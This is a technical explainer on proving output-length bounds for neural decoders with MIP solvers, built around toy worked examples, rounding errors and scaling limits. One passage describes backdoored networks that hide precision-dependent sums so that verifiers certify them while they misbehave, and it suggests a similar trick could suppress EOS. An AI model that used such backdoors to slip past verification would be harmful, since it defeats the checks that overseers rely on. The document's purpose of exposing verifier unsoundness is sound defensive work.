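The encoding is exact only if the decoder consists of linear operations and ReLUs, as the digit model's recurrent decoder does. The captioning and translation models in the same work use gates based on curved functions, which no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce exactly.

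### The objective

The constraints so far describe every run of the decoder on every input in S. The objective has to single out the runs that go on too long. An input is a counterexample exactly when the smallest of its first K + 1 continuation margins is positive. The solver therefore looks for the input that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

max over x in S of min over t = 1, …, K + 1 of { max over z ≠ EOS of oₜ[z] − oₜ[EOS] }

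If the optimum is positive, the input that attains it produces an output longer than K, so the specification is false. If the optimum is negative, EOS outscores all other tokens at some step no later than K + 1 on every input in S, so the specification is true. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a similar test for adversarial attacks in general, where a negative optimum proves that the network is robust.

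The minimum is easy to express in a MIP. The program constrains a variable μ to be at most the margin at each step, and the solver maximizes μ. The largest μ that satisfies all K + 1 constraints equals the smallest margin. The maximum over tokens other than EOS is harder and needs its own 0-or-1 variables, much like those for the greedy choice. The largest logit overall, mₜ, can't replace this maximum because mₜ − oₜ[EOS] is zero whenever EOS has the largest logit and is never negative. A true specification would then give an optimum of zero instead of a negative number.

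An alternative is to drop the objective, set cₜ[EOS] = 0 at all K + 1 steps, and check whether the constraints have a solution. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* similarly states its question about classifiers as a system of constraints that has a solution only if the network can make a mistake.

When unrolling the network, it is easy to get the number of steps wrong by one. Wang and colleagues describe unrolling it for K steps to search for outputs of at least K tokens. Refuting a bound of "at most K" requires K + 1 steps, because a counterexample has at least K + 1 tokens.

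### Why the program has no stopping rule

A real decoder stops when it picks EOS, but the unrolled program always computes all K + 1 steps. If the program picks EOS at step 2, it still feeds the EOS embedding into step 3 and computes logits that the real decoder would never compute.

These extra steps cannot change the verdict, which depends only on the sign of the smallest margin. If EOS has the highest logit at step 2, the margin there is negative, so the smallest of the K + 1 margins is negative too, however large the later ones are. If EOS never has the highest logit in the first K + 1 steps, the program computes exactly what the real decoder does. The size of the smallest margin can be misleading, though, because a very negative margin may come from a step the real decoder never runs.

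### A worked example

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list the constraints for a toy model with two pixels and two tokens, but without numerical weights. An even smaller model makes it possible to follow the whole calculation by hand. Its input is a single number x, which need not lie between −1 and 1 like a pixel. Its vocabulary has two tokens, a and EOS, and its state at step t is a single number hₜ:

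h₁ = ReLU(x)

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(hₜ − 1) after token a

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(hₜ) after EOS

The embedding of a is −1 and the embedding of EOS is 0. The logit of a is hₜ, the logit of EOS is always 0.5, and the continuation margin is hₜ − 0.5.

The reference input is x = 2.2. The first state is 2.2, so the margin is 1.7 and the decoder picks a. The second state is 1.2, so the margin is 0.7 and the decoder picks a again. The third state is 0.2, so the margin is −0.3 and the decoder picks EOS. The output is "a a", which has length 2. The specification is that every x within a given radius of 2.2 has an output of at most K = 2 tokens, so the program covers three steps.

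Interval arithmetic gives the following limits for the numbers that enter the three ReLUs. The input to the first is x itself.

| Number entering the ReLU | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Step 2 | 1.0 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Step 3 | 0 to 2.4 | −0.2 to 2.6 |

At each step after the first, the lower limit falls by 1, as if the model had output "a", and the upper limit stays the same, as if the model had output EOS. No single run can do both at the same step. At radius 0.4, the input to the third ReLU actually lies between −0.2 and 0.6, far below the upper limit of 2.6.

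At radius 0.2, all three ReLUs are stable, so the only 0-or-1 variables are those for the greedy choice. Since cₜ[EOS] = 1 − cₜ[a], the states are

h₁ = x

h₂ = h₁ − c₁[a]

h₃ = h₂ − c₂[a]

and the constraints on the greedy choice at step 2 are

m₂ ≥ h₂ and m₂ ≥ 0.5

m₂ ≤ h₂ + 1.4 · (1 − c₂[a])

m₂ ≤ 0.5 + 1.9 · (1 − c₂[EOS])

The constants are 2.4 − 1.0 and 2.4 − 0.5. Step 1 has the same constraints with 0.4 in place of 1.4. The third choice needs no such constraints, because the program includes nothing after it. The margins are already linear because there is only one token other than EOS. The program maximizes μ subject to μ ≤ hₜ − 0.5 at each of the three steps.

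The solver first solves the relaxation. The best solution has x = 2.4 and c₁[a] = 1, but c₂[a] = 0.474, as if the decoder had picked only part of token a. The third state is then 1.4 − 0.474 = 0.926, and the smallest margin is +0.426. This margin is positive, but it doesn't settle the question on its own because the decoder can't pick part of a token.

So the solver branches on c₂[a]. If c₂[a] is 0, the decoder picks EOS at step 2, which requires m₂ ≤ 0.5. But m₂ is at least h₂, and h₂ is at least 1.0, so this branch has no solution. If c₂[a] is 1, the third state is at most 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 and the smallest margin is at most −0.1. Every binary variable is now 0 or 1, so −0.1 is the true optimum. Because it is negative, the specification holds for every x between 2.0 and 2.4.

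At radius 0.4, the third ReLU has limits of −0.2 and 2.6 and needs a switch. Writing p₃ = h₂ − c₂[a] for its input, the constraints are

h₃ ≥ 0

h₃ ≥ p₃

h₃ ≤ 2.6 · s

h₃ ≤ p₃ + 0.2 · (1 − s)

s = 0 or s = 1

For x = 2.6, the input p₃ is 0.6. Setting s = 0 would require 0.6 ≤ h₃ ≤ 0, which is impossible, so s = 1 and h₃ = 0.6. For x = 1.8, p₃ is −0.2. Setting s = 1 would require 0 ≤ h₃ ≤ −0.2, which is also impossible, so s = 0 and h₃ = 0.

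In the greedy constraints, the constant for token a becomes 0.8 at step 1 and 1.8 at step 2, and the constant for EOS becomes 2.1 at both steps. The table shows the search when the solver branches first on c₂[a] and then on s.

| Choices fixed so far | Largest possible value of μ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.685 |
| c₂[a] = 0 | No solution |
| c₂[a] = 1 | 0.243 |
| c₂[a] = 1 and s = 0 | −0.5 |
| c₂[a] = 1 and s = 1 | 0.1 |

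The value of 0.243 comes from the triangle relaxation. Once the model has picked *a* twice, p₃ is at most 0.6, but the relaxed ReLU allows h₃ to reach 2.6 × 0.8 / 2.8 = 0.743. With s = 1, h₃ falls to 0.6 and the margin to +0.1. This is a real solution and the best one.

The optimum is at x = 2.6, and running the model on that input confirms it. The first three states are 2.6, 1.6 and 0.6, all above 0.5, so the decoder picks the token "a" three times. The fourth state is 0, and the decoder picks EOS. The output has three tokens, one more than the specification allows, so the specification is false at radius 0.4.

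For x = 1.4, the states are 1.4 and 0.4, so EOS scores highest at step 2, with a margin of −0.1. The program still computes a third state of 0.4, also with a margin of −0.1. If the embedding of EOS were 5 instead of 0, the third state would be 5.4 and its margin 4.9, but the smallest margin would still be −0.1.

Leaving out tokens that cannot have the highest logit makes both problems easier. At radius 0.4, the logit of a at step 1 is at least 1.8, above the 0.5 of EOS, so the model must pick a, and the state at step 2 lies between 0.8 and 1.6. The model must then pick a again, which puts the state at step 3 between −0.2 and 0.6. With these limits, the relaxation gives the exact optimum of 0.1 before any branching. At radius 0.2, the same reasoning shows that the third state is at most 0.4, which proves the specification without a solver.

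A limit that is too narrow can lead the solver to accept a false specification. In the example, if a bug replaced the third ReLU's upper limit of 2.6 with 0.4, the constraints would exclude every x above 2.4. At radius 0.4 the solver would then report an optimum of −0.1, which would count as a proof even though the specification is false.

### At the critical radius

For a radius r in this example, the largest third state is (2.2 + r) − 2, so the optimum is r − 0.3, which changes sign at r = 0.3. At this radius, the input x = 2.5 gives a third state of 0.5, where a and EOS tie, and the specification holds only if the decoder breaks the tie in favour of EOS.

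Just below the critical radius, the specification is true however ties are broken, but the optimum is so close to zero that a solver's rounding can matter. Hojny and colleagues note that virtually all MIP solvers round numbers and accept small constraint violations, so they cannot guarantee that accumulated rounding errors don't affect the result. Version 10 of SCIP is the first to offer an exact mode, which solves linear MIPs with rational coefficients without any tolerance. It can also write out a certificate of its steps that an independent program can check. The certificate covers only the MIP given to the solver, so it would not reveal the faulty limit of 0.4, which was already in the constraints.

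## Running the solver and reading its verdict

Wang and colleagues ran SCIP on programs of this kind for one trained model, the one that reads handwritten digits. To make each picture, they placed one to three digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at random horizontal positions without overlap. They used 50,000 pictures for training and kept 10,000 for testing.

The model is small. Its encoder, which turns the picture into a vector, has two convolutional and two fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The decoder is a recurrent network with ReLU activation, and its state and each token embedding have 32 numbers. After only 300 training steps, the model's output was correct for 91.2 percent of the test pictures.

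The solver ran for up to 30 minutes on each picture to determine whether any change within the radius could make the output longer than the true label.

At small radii the solver proved that no such change exists. At large radii the researchers found counterexamples. At radii in between, the solver often ran out of time, leaving a large proportion of the pictures "unknown". Wang and colleagues give the shares for each radius only in a chart, so the result is best taken as showing qualitatively that exact proofs of a length bound are feasible for a very small model and small changes to its input.

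Two details affect how much those proofs mean. The first is that they use the length of the true label as the bound, while the attacks on the same model counted any output longer than the model's original output. If the model misses a digit, an attack that restores it lengthens the output without violating the specification. If the model adds a digit to the unaltered picture, the specification is false at every radius, even zero. This can happen for at most 8.8 percent of the test pictures, since the model reads the rest correctly.

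If pictures are stored with 256 levels per pixel, the boxes of radius 0.001 and 0.005 contain no picture except the original, so a proof for those boxes is useful only if someone can give the model finer pixel values.

### What a timeout leaves open

The solver can reach a verdict without finding the optimum. It refutes the specification as soon as it finds a real run whose smallest continuation margin is positive, and proves it once it establishes an upper bound below zero on the smallest margin of every run. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

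The one-number model from the worked example shows all three outcomes. Suppose the solver starts with the reference input, x = 2.2, whose smallest margin over three steps is −0.3.

| Point in the search | Best margin found | Upper limit | Verdict if the solver stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.4, before branching | −0.3 | 0.685 | Unknown |
| Radius 0.4, with c₂[a] = 1 | −0.3 | 0.243 | Unknown |
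| Radius 0.4, after trying x = 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.243 | Refuted |
| Radius 0.2, with c₂[a] = 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Proved |

A result at one radius may also resolve an "unknown" at another. For a given picture, the box for a small radius lies inside the box for a larger one. With the same K, a proof therefore covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample also refutes the specification at all larger radii. If the solver times out at 0.005 but finds a proof at 0.01, that proof covers 0.005 too. The critical radius for each picture, at which the specification stops being true, lies between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample.

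### Proofs and failed attacks

A failed attack doesn't prove the bound, because a proof must cover every input in the domain, a box containing infinitely many points. Ten thousand steps of gradient descent test only ten thousand of them.

*SoundnessBench* contains networks built to show this difference. It trains classifiers to give wrong answers at random points within the permitted distance of original inputs, while repeatedly attacking them and training them to answer correctly on whatever the attacks find. It keeps the wrong answer's lead small, because a large lead makes the planted point easier to find, and discards every case that a stronger attack can still break. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A developer who relied on those attacks would wrongly conclude in all 206 cases that the network is robust. These classifiers are artificial, so they can't show how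 often ordinary training leaves such points in a decoder.

The same networks exposed bugs that led three established verifiers to "prove" properties with planted counterexamples. One of these verifiers was α,β-CROWN, which later took first place in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier, at the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark, but the result was unsound because of problems in its use of an external solver. No entrant had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers could not have revealed the mistake. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug.

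Proofs and attacks are most informative together. In an invented example with 100 pictures, the solver proves the specification for 60, an attack breaks it for 15, and 25 remain unknown. The specification is then true for at least 60 percent of the pictures, because of the proofs, and at most 85 percent, because of the counterexamples. These results don't determine where in that range the true share lies. The unknown cases are the ones neither method could settle, so there is no reason to expect them to divide in the same proportion as the others.

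The range describes those 100 pictures. If they are a random sample, the range for the population they came from is wider because of sampling error, roughly 50 to 91 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level for each end. More solver time can raise the lower end and a better attack can lower the upper end, but only a larger sample reduces the sampling error.

### The captioning model remains an open case

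On Show-and-Tell, the model that captions photographs, one attack in 500 produced a caption of more than 20 words. With no proofs and one counterexample, this way of counting puts the share of photographs for which a 20-word bound holds at that radius between 0 and 99.8 percent.

Wang and colleagues say they developed the verifier to find out whether the attacks failed because the model was robust or because the attack was too weak. However, they ran the verifier only on the digit model, and their encoding cannot represent Show-and-Tell exactly because of the curved gates in its decoder. Their conclusion mentions a proved length bound for "the image-captioning model", which a reader could easily take to mean Show-and-Tell, but the proofs concern the digit model. The question is still unanswered for Show-and-Tell.

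### One step too few or too many

Taken literally, the K-step unrolling that Wang and colleagues describe would make the solver report counterexamples to bounds that hold. If the model correctly reads a picture of two digits, a digit outscores EOS at both of the first two steps, so a two-step program would have a positive optimum even on the unaltered picture. Since Wang and colleagues did obtain proofs, their code presumably ran for one step more than the number of digits, perhaps because they counted EOS as part of the length.

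Including an extra step is the more dangerous error, because a program with K + 2 steps can prove only that the output has at most K + 1 tokens. Anyone who reads its verdict as a bound of K may accept a false specification.

Both errors show up in a test at radius zero, where the domain contains one input and the solver's verdict has to agree with an ordinary run of the model. The test should include an input whose output has exactly K tokens, which satisfies the bound, and one whose output has K + 1 tokens, which violates it. An input far from the bound would give the right verdict even with the wrong number of steps.

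### An optimum of zero

Wang and colleagues explain what positive and negative optima mean, but not what an optimum of zero means. The optimum can be zero by coincidence, when the radius is exactly critical. It can also be zero when the bound holds comfortably, because the program continues to compute steps after EOS.

In the one-number model at radius 0.4, every output has at most three tokens, so the specification with K = 3 is true. Its program has four steps. At x = 2.5, the third state is 0.5, where the tokens a and EOS tie. The constraints allow the solver to pick EOS, whose embedding is 0, so the fourth state is also 0.5 and the fourth margin is also zero. The smallest margin on this run is zero and no other run does better, so the optimum is zero, even though the real decoder stops within the bound however it breaks the tie.

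A solver that rounds might report this optimum as slightly positive or slightly negative, so its verdict would depend on the rounding. The version of the program without an objective avoids this by setting cₜ[EOS] = 0 at every step. At x = 2.5, the solver then has to pick a at step 3. This makes the fourth state 0, where only EOS can be picked, and the program has no solution, which proves the bound.

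### Rounding in the solver and in the model

Rounding can also produce a false proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) looked for such proofs in MIPVerify, the verifier behind *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Jia and Rinard took 32 images from each of two datasets for which MIPVerify had proved that a classifier's answer could not change. They darkened each image until the proof only just held, used the verifier to find the input with the smallest margin in the box of allowed inputs, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ without leaving the box.

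Jia and Rinard tried this against five ways of computing the same convolutions, for a total of 320 cases, and found a misclassified image in 82 of them. The dataset of color photographs accounted for 66 and the digits for 16. The convolution method with the largest rounding error accounted for 32 of the 82. These results show that proofs with a margin near zero deserve little trust. However, 82 in 320 is a poor estimate of the error rate on ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove.

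Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving the property for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the gap is large enough to absorb the error. An exact solver is only part of a remedy, because the limits l and u would also have to be computed exactly and the deployed network would still round its results.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) study the deployed network's rounding in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. The researchers hid such sums in a digit classifier and used them to trigger wrong answers. One version was 98.11 percent accurate at one precision and 0.11 percent accurate at the other. Another reacted to the order of additions. In one graphics-processor setup, its accuracy was 0.11 percent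 on single images and 98.11 percent on batches of ten.

All eight verifiers the researchers tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition, though the latter never activated in the environments they tried. Someone had to build these networks maliciously, and there is no reason to expect such sums in an ordinary model. But an operator who verifies a model from an untrusted source can't assume that rounding effects will be small. A similar backdoor could presumably keep the EOS logit low on one type of processor.

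Decoders have an additional weakness, because rounding can flip a near-tie at any step. Even if EOS wins by a wide margin at the end of every run in exact arithmetic, an earlier flip between two ordinary tokens may produce a sequence that the proof doesn't cover.

The encoding can allow for this if a limit on the rounding error is known. Suppose that, for the same input and the same preceding tokens, each logit in the deployed model is within e of its exact value. The token that the deployed model picks then has an exact logit at most 2e below the highest. So the greedy constraint becomes

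mₜ ≤ oₜ[z] + 2e + (U − l[z]) · (1 − cₜ[z])

With cₜ[EOS] = 0 at all K + 1 steps, the program now includes every overlong output that the deployed model could produce. If the program has no solution and the solver is exact, the bound also holds for the deployed model. But this enlarges the set of runs to exclude, so some proofs will fail.

Finding e is the hard part. Jia and Rinard note that such error limits depend on how the software carries out each operation, and that a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip may invalidate them. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic covers the deployed network's result when both use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. The deployed network must therefore use the same order on every run, which many parallel processors don't do. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid,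 so that rounding to the grid removes the error completely.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues for this on the grounds that idealized models and the usual exchange formats hide number types and numerical optimizations. It also reports that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

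### A different decoder or input

The deployed system can also differ from the encoding in ways unrelated to rounding. It may penalize repeated tokens, forbid EOS before a minimum length, or use beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and chooses among them at the end. Any of these can change where the output stops, so a proof about plain greedy decoding does not apply. The proof also does not apply if the service resizes or rescales pictures differently from the encoding.

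Running ordinary inputs through both the program and the deployed system exposes most differences between them. One fixes the program's pixels to those of a reference picture, solves the program, and compares the tokens and logits at each step with the deployed system's. A discrepancy much larger than rounding error points to a mistake in the encoding or the preprocessing.

Sample runs can also test the limits the encoding depends on. ACT, one of the verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, checks whether values from actual runs stay within the bounds it computed. In the one-number model, a run at x = 2.6 would reveal the faulty limit of 0.4, because the third state is 0.6, but a run at x = 2.2 would not reveal it.

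The input domain can also differ. The example in Wang and colleagues' appendix omits the condition that every pixel lies between −1 and 1. A proof for the resulting larger box also holds for the smaller one, but a counterexample may not be valid there, because it can contain a pixel value, such as −1.1, that no real picture has.

### Checking a reported counterexample

The check starts by converting the input that the solver returns to the number format that the deployed model accepts. Every pixel must still be within the limits. Jia and Rinard required this in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision. For pictures with 256 levels, rounding moves a pixel by up to 0.0039, which can push it outside the limits or bring the output back below the given length. If no picture file is a counterexample, the solver's result refutes the claim for real-valued pixels but not for picture files.

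The next step is to run the deployed preprocessing and model on the converted input for K + 1 decoding steps. If EOS does not appear, the output is too long and the specification is false for that system. This check does not use the logits that the solver reports. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* similarly ignores the outputs that tools submit and recomputes them from the inputs.

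Near-ties need more care. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the recomputed output satisfies its condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the organizers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. A similar precaution for a length bound is to record, at each step, the continuation margin and the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens. If either is tiny, it is worth repeating the run with other batch sizes and processors, and reporting the configurations in which the output was too long.

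If EOS appears early in the real run, comparing that run with the solver's solution, which lists the token chosen at each step, shows where the two computations first diverge. A tiny gap between the logits at that step suggests rounding or a tie, and a large gap suggests an error in the encoding. In either case the specification remains unproved, since another input in the domain may still violate it.

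## Why exact verification stops at small models

The digit model is about as easy to verify as a decoder can be. It has a tiny vocabulary, writes only a few tokens and uses no nonlinear function except ReLU, yet the solver often reached its half-hour limit at medium radii. A larger decoder makes the problem harder in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, a faster solver doesn't help with a function that the program cannot represent.

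### The number of variables

The version of the program without an objective needs a 0-or-1 variable for every token at each of the K + 1 steps. If the digit model's vocabulary consists of the ten digits and EOS, a bound of K = 3 requires 11 × 4 = 44 of these variables. The decoder's state has 32 numbers, so its ReLUs add at most 32 × 4 = 128 0-or-1 variables, and the encoder adds more.

For comparison, the 2019 translation model has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, and its ordinary translations met a bound of K = 75. If its output vocabulary is about the same size, verifying that bound requires 36,548 × 76 variables, or about 2.8 million, for the token choices alone.

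The equations that connect these variables also take a lot of memory. In the translation model, each token embedding has 1,024 numbers, and each number in the next input is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Feeding one token back into the model therefore takes about 37 million coefficients, compared with 32 × 11 = 352 in the digit model. Over 75 steps the total is 2.8 billion, which would take about 22 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The equations for the logits need about the same number of additional coefficients.

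These counts assume that any token might have the highest logit at any step. If a verifier could rule out all but five tokens at each step, 380 variables would be enough for the translation model. Whether it can do this depends on how tight its bounds on the logits are.

### Limits that widen at every step

In the one-number model at radius 0.2, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.4 for the third state, although no input takes it above 0.4. The bound is too high because the intervals do not record which token the decoder chose.

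The loose limit weakens the relaxation through the constant in the greedy constraint. At step 2, with U for the upper limit on the logits, the constraint for EOS is

m₂ ≤ 0.5 + (U − 0.5) · (1 − c₂[EOS])

For x = 2.4, the second state is 1.4, so m₂ must be at least 1.4. Since 1 − c₂[EOS] equals c₂[a], the constraint becomes

c₂[a] ≥ 0.9 / (U − 0.5)

A larger U lets the relaxed solver pick a smaller fraction of a and so subtract less from the state. The table gives the results for x = 2.4 with the true limit, the interval limit and a limit ten times as large.

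| U at step 2 | Smallest c₂[a] | Third state | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2.4 | 0.474 | 0.926 | 0.426 |
| 24 | 0.038 | 1.362 | 0.862 |

With U = 1.4, the relaxed margin is negative for every input in the domain, which proves the specification without branching. With U = 2.4, the solver has to branch on c₂[a] to rule out a run that the decoder cannot perform. One extra branch adds negligible computation here, but a large program may have thousands of such fractions, and each branch can leave others unresolved.

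Loose limits affect the ReLUs in the same way. The triangle relaxation overshoots the real ReLU most at p = 0, where the gap is

−l · u / (u − l)

The gap is 0.5 with limits of −1 and 1, and 5 with limits of −10 and 10. Wider limits also make more ReLUs unstable.

In the one-number model, the excess grows by only 1 per step, because the model never multiplies its state by anything. A real recurrent network multiplies its state by a weight matrix at every step, and the excess can then grow exponentially. Consider a state of two numbers, a and b, which each step replaces with

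a′ = ReLU(10 + 0.6(a − 10) − 0.8(b − 10))

b′ = ReLU(10 + 0.8(a − 10) + 0.6(b − 10))

This rotates the point (a, b) around (10, 10) without changing its distance from that center. If both numbers start within 0.1 of 10, they stay within 0.142 of 10 at every step. Interval arithmetic does not account for the rotation. It adds 0.6 and 0.8, which multiplies the width of both intervals by 1.4 at every step. After 4 steps, the intervals reach 0.38 on either side of 10, which may still be tight enough for a proof. After 14 steps, they reach 11.1 on either side, so their lower limits are below zero and both ReLUs count as unstable, even though their inputs never come near zero. Proving a bound of 75 tokens would require 76 steps.

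A large vocabulary makes the problem worse when the chosen token is fed back into the network. Wang and colleagues bound each coordinate of the next input by its minimum and maximum over all token embeddings. If a coordinate's values follow a normal distribution, these extremes lie on average about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean for 11 tokens and about 4.2 for 36,548 tokens. The resulting box also contains infinitely many vectors that match no token, and the bounds computed by interval arithmetic must hold for all of them.

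### Functions that are not piecewise linear

The ReLU encoding cannot exactly represent the curved gates in the translation and captioning models. These models use long short-term memory units (LSTMs), whose gates are sigmoid functions:

σ(p) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵖ)

An LSTM also multiplies its gates by other values that depend on the input. The product of two such values is not linear in the input, even when both values are.

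A verifier can replace a sigmoid curve with short straight segments and allow for the error. Keeping the error within 0.001 for inputs between −8 and 8 takes 56 segments of equal width, since each can be at most 0.288 wide. An LSTM decoder with four layers of 1,024 units and three gates per unit evaluates 12,288 sigmoids at each step. With one 0-or-1 variable per segment, 76 steps would take about 52 million variables, before counting the products. Segments of unequal width would reduce the number. But the verifier would still be using an approximation, so it could be sound and still fail to prove some specifications that hold by a small margin.

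Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a similar problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the computation in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Each layer has a feed-forward part, made of linear maps and ReLUs, which fits the encoding, and an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

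The encoding fails at each step of attention. The score multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input, softmax exponentiates and divides, and the weighted sum multiplies the softmax outputs by vectors that also depend on the input. Unlike the final softmax over the vocabulary, the softmax inside each attention layer cannot be left out, and it is hard to bound even approximately.

The difficulty remains when attention is rewritten in another form. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* describes a recurrent network that computes attention, but the network's updates use sigmoids and logarithms. It then approximates the network with a weighted automaton, a finite-state model for which classical verification algorithms exist. The method builds the automaton from a table with one row and one column for every string up to a chosen length. With 36,548 tokens and strings of at most two tokens,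 the table would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ entries.

### A changed token changes every later step

Within a single decoding step, a small enough change to the pixels moves every logit only slightly. But if the change flips a token, the next step's input jumps from one embedding to another.

Because of this, adding a third token, b, to the one-number model can let a change of 0.02 in the input turn a two-token output into one that never ends. Let b have embedding 0 and logit 2hₜ − 2.3, which exceeds the logit of a when the state is above 2.3. For x = 2.29, the decoder picks a twice and then EOS, as before. For x = 2.31, it picks b, which leaves the state at 2.31, so it picks b at every later step.

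For inputs between 2.0 and 2.4, the second state lies either between 1.0 and 1.3 after a, or between 2.3 and 2.4 after b. A single interval covering both ranges must run from 1.0 to 2.4, and no input produces most of the states in it. Keeping the two ranges separate gives exact limits, but the verifier then has two problems to solve, and each can split again at the next step.

Training a network so that its outputs change more slowly with its inputs (limiting its Lipschitz constant) makes it harder for a small change to flip a token, but this only partly helps. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits apply to distances between embeddings rather than differences between strings, and become too loose when multiplied over many layers. Once a token has flipped, the limit has to cover the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings, however small the original change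 was.

### With no limit on the number of steps

A length specification sets a bound K, so a verifier has to consider only K + 1 steps. Without a bound, it would have to determine whether the output ends at all. No algorithm can do this for every recurrent network with rational weights, or for every input to some systems built around transformers, if their memory and precision are unlimited.

The argument uses Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, each with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for reading and writing symbols. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine eventually halts. If a decoder can imitate every Turing machine, the question about its output is at least as hard to answer.

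Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of lecture notes, treat the ability of recurrent networks to do this, which is known as Turing completeness. The standard idea is to store an unlimited stack of binary digits in one number s between 0 and 1. With b for a digit, the operations are

push b: s becomes s/4 + (2b + 1)/4

read the top digit: b = ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3)

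remove it: s becomes 4s − (2b + 1)

Starting from s = 0, pushing 1 gives 3/4, and then pushing 0 gives 7/16. Reading the top digit now gives 0, and removing it restores 3/4. Two such stacks hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the machine's position, and other units select the operation. Every step uses only multiplication by constants, addition and ReLU, so an ordinary recurrent network can carry it out.

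For transformers, the memory is the text itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s. A Lag system reads the first symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols to the end according to a fixed rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats. Symbols copied to the end eventually return to the front, so the string works as a circular memory. The researchers built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. They found a prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly under greedy decoding.

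*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) does the same with an open model from the Llama 4 family and a smaller system of 1,857 rules. It also does so with untrained networks that have random weights, after training a separate code to translate the symbols into network inputs and back. The ability to compute anything therefore doesn't depend on what a model has learned, and there is no reason to expect a particular style of training to remove it.

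No program can correctly determine, for every input to such a system, whether the output ever ends. Suppose one could. We could then encode any Turing machine and its tape as an input, and the system would simulate the machine step by step, emitting its halt symbol exactly when the machine halts. By determining whether the output ends, the program would also determine whether the machine halts, but Turing showed that no program can do this in every case.

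The weights are the same in every case and the domain contains a single input, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual network or a large domain. But the result rules out only a method that works for all inputs. Particular cases can be easy, such as a model whose first output token is always EOS.

### Why real models escape the proof

Both constructions need resources that deployed models lack. The recurrent network needs unlimited precision, because each digit on the stack uses two more bits of s. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 digits.

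The transformer result requires text of unlimited length and an unusual way of decoding. Schuurmans and colleagues move the model's window forward from the start of the string and append the output to the end. In some contexts, the model must append two symbols when the window moves past one. If it could append only one each time, the memory would never grow, and the system would be only as powerful as a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine with a tape of fixed length. Lewandowski and colleagues note that ordinary decoding stops at a halt token or when the context window is full. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, theorists commonly allow inputs of any length and let precision grow with the logarithm of that length, whereas real context windows are fixed, for example at 256,000 tokens.

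Whether an output ever stops is decidable if the decoder has finite memory. Suppose that a decoder chooses each token using only the last N tokens and does its arithmetic the same way every time. If the same window of N tokens comes up twice before EOS, the decoder will repeat everything in between forever. There are finitely many windows, so the decoder must either reach EOS or repeat one. In the worst case, running it until then takes too long to be useful, since a vocabulary of 36,548 and a window of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁵⁶³ windows. But if the output starts repeating a single token, that token soon fills the window. If the decoder then picks it again, this proves that the output never ends for that input.

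If K is fixed and the domain is finite, the length specification can be decided by testing every input, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. At 1,000 outputs a second, testing every two-token input to the translation model would take about 15 days, and testing every three-token input would take about 1,500 years.

For a ReLU network with rational weights, the length bound is also decidable over a pixel box with infinitely many points, because there are finitely many combinations of ReLU on/off states and token choices, and each combination reduces to a linear program. For networks with exponentials, it is less clear whether the bound is decidable in exact arithmetic, because Alfred Tarski's question of whether an algorithm can decide all first-order statements about real numbers and exponentials is still open.

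### What general verifiers handle today

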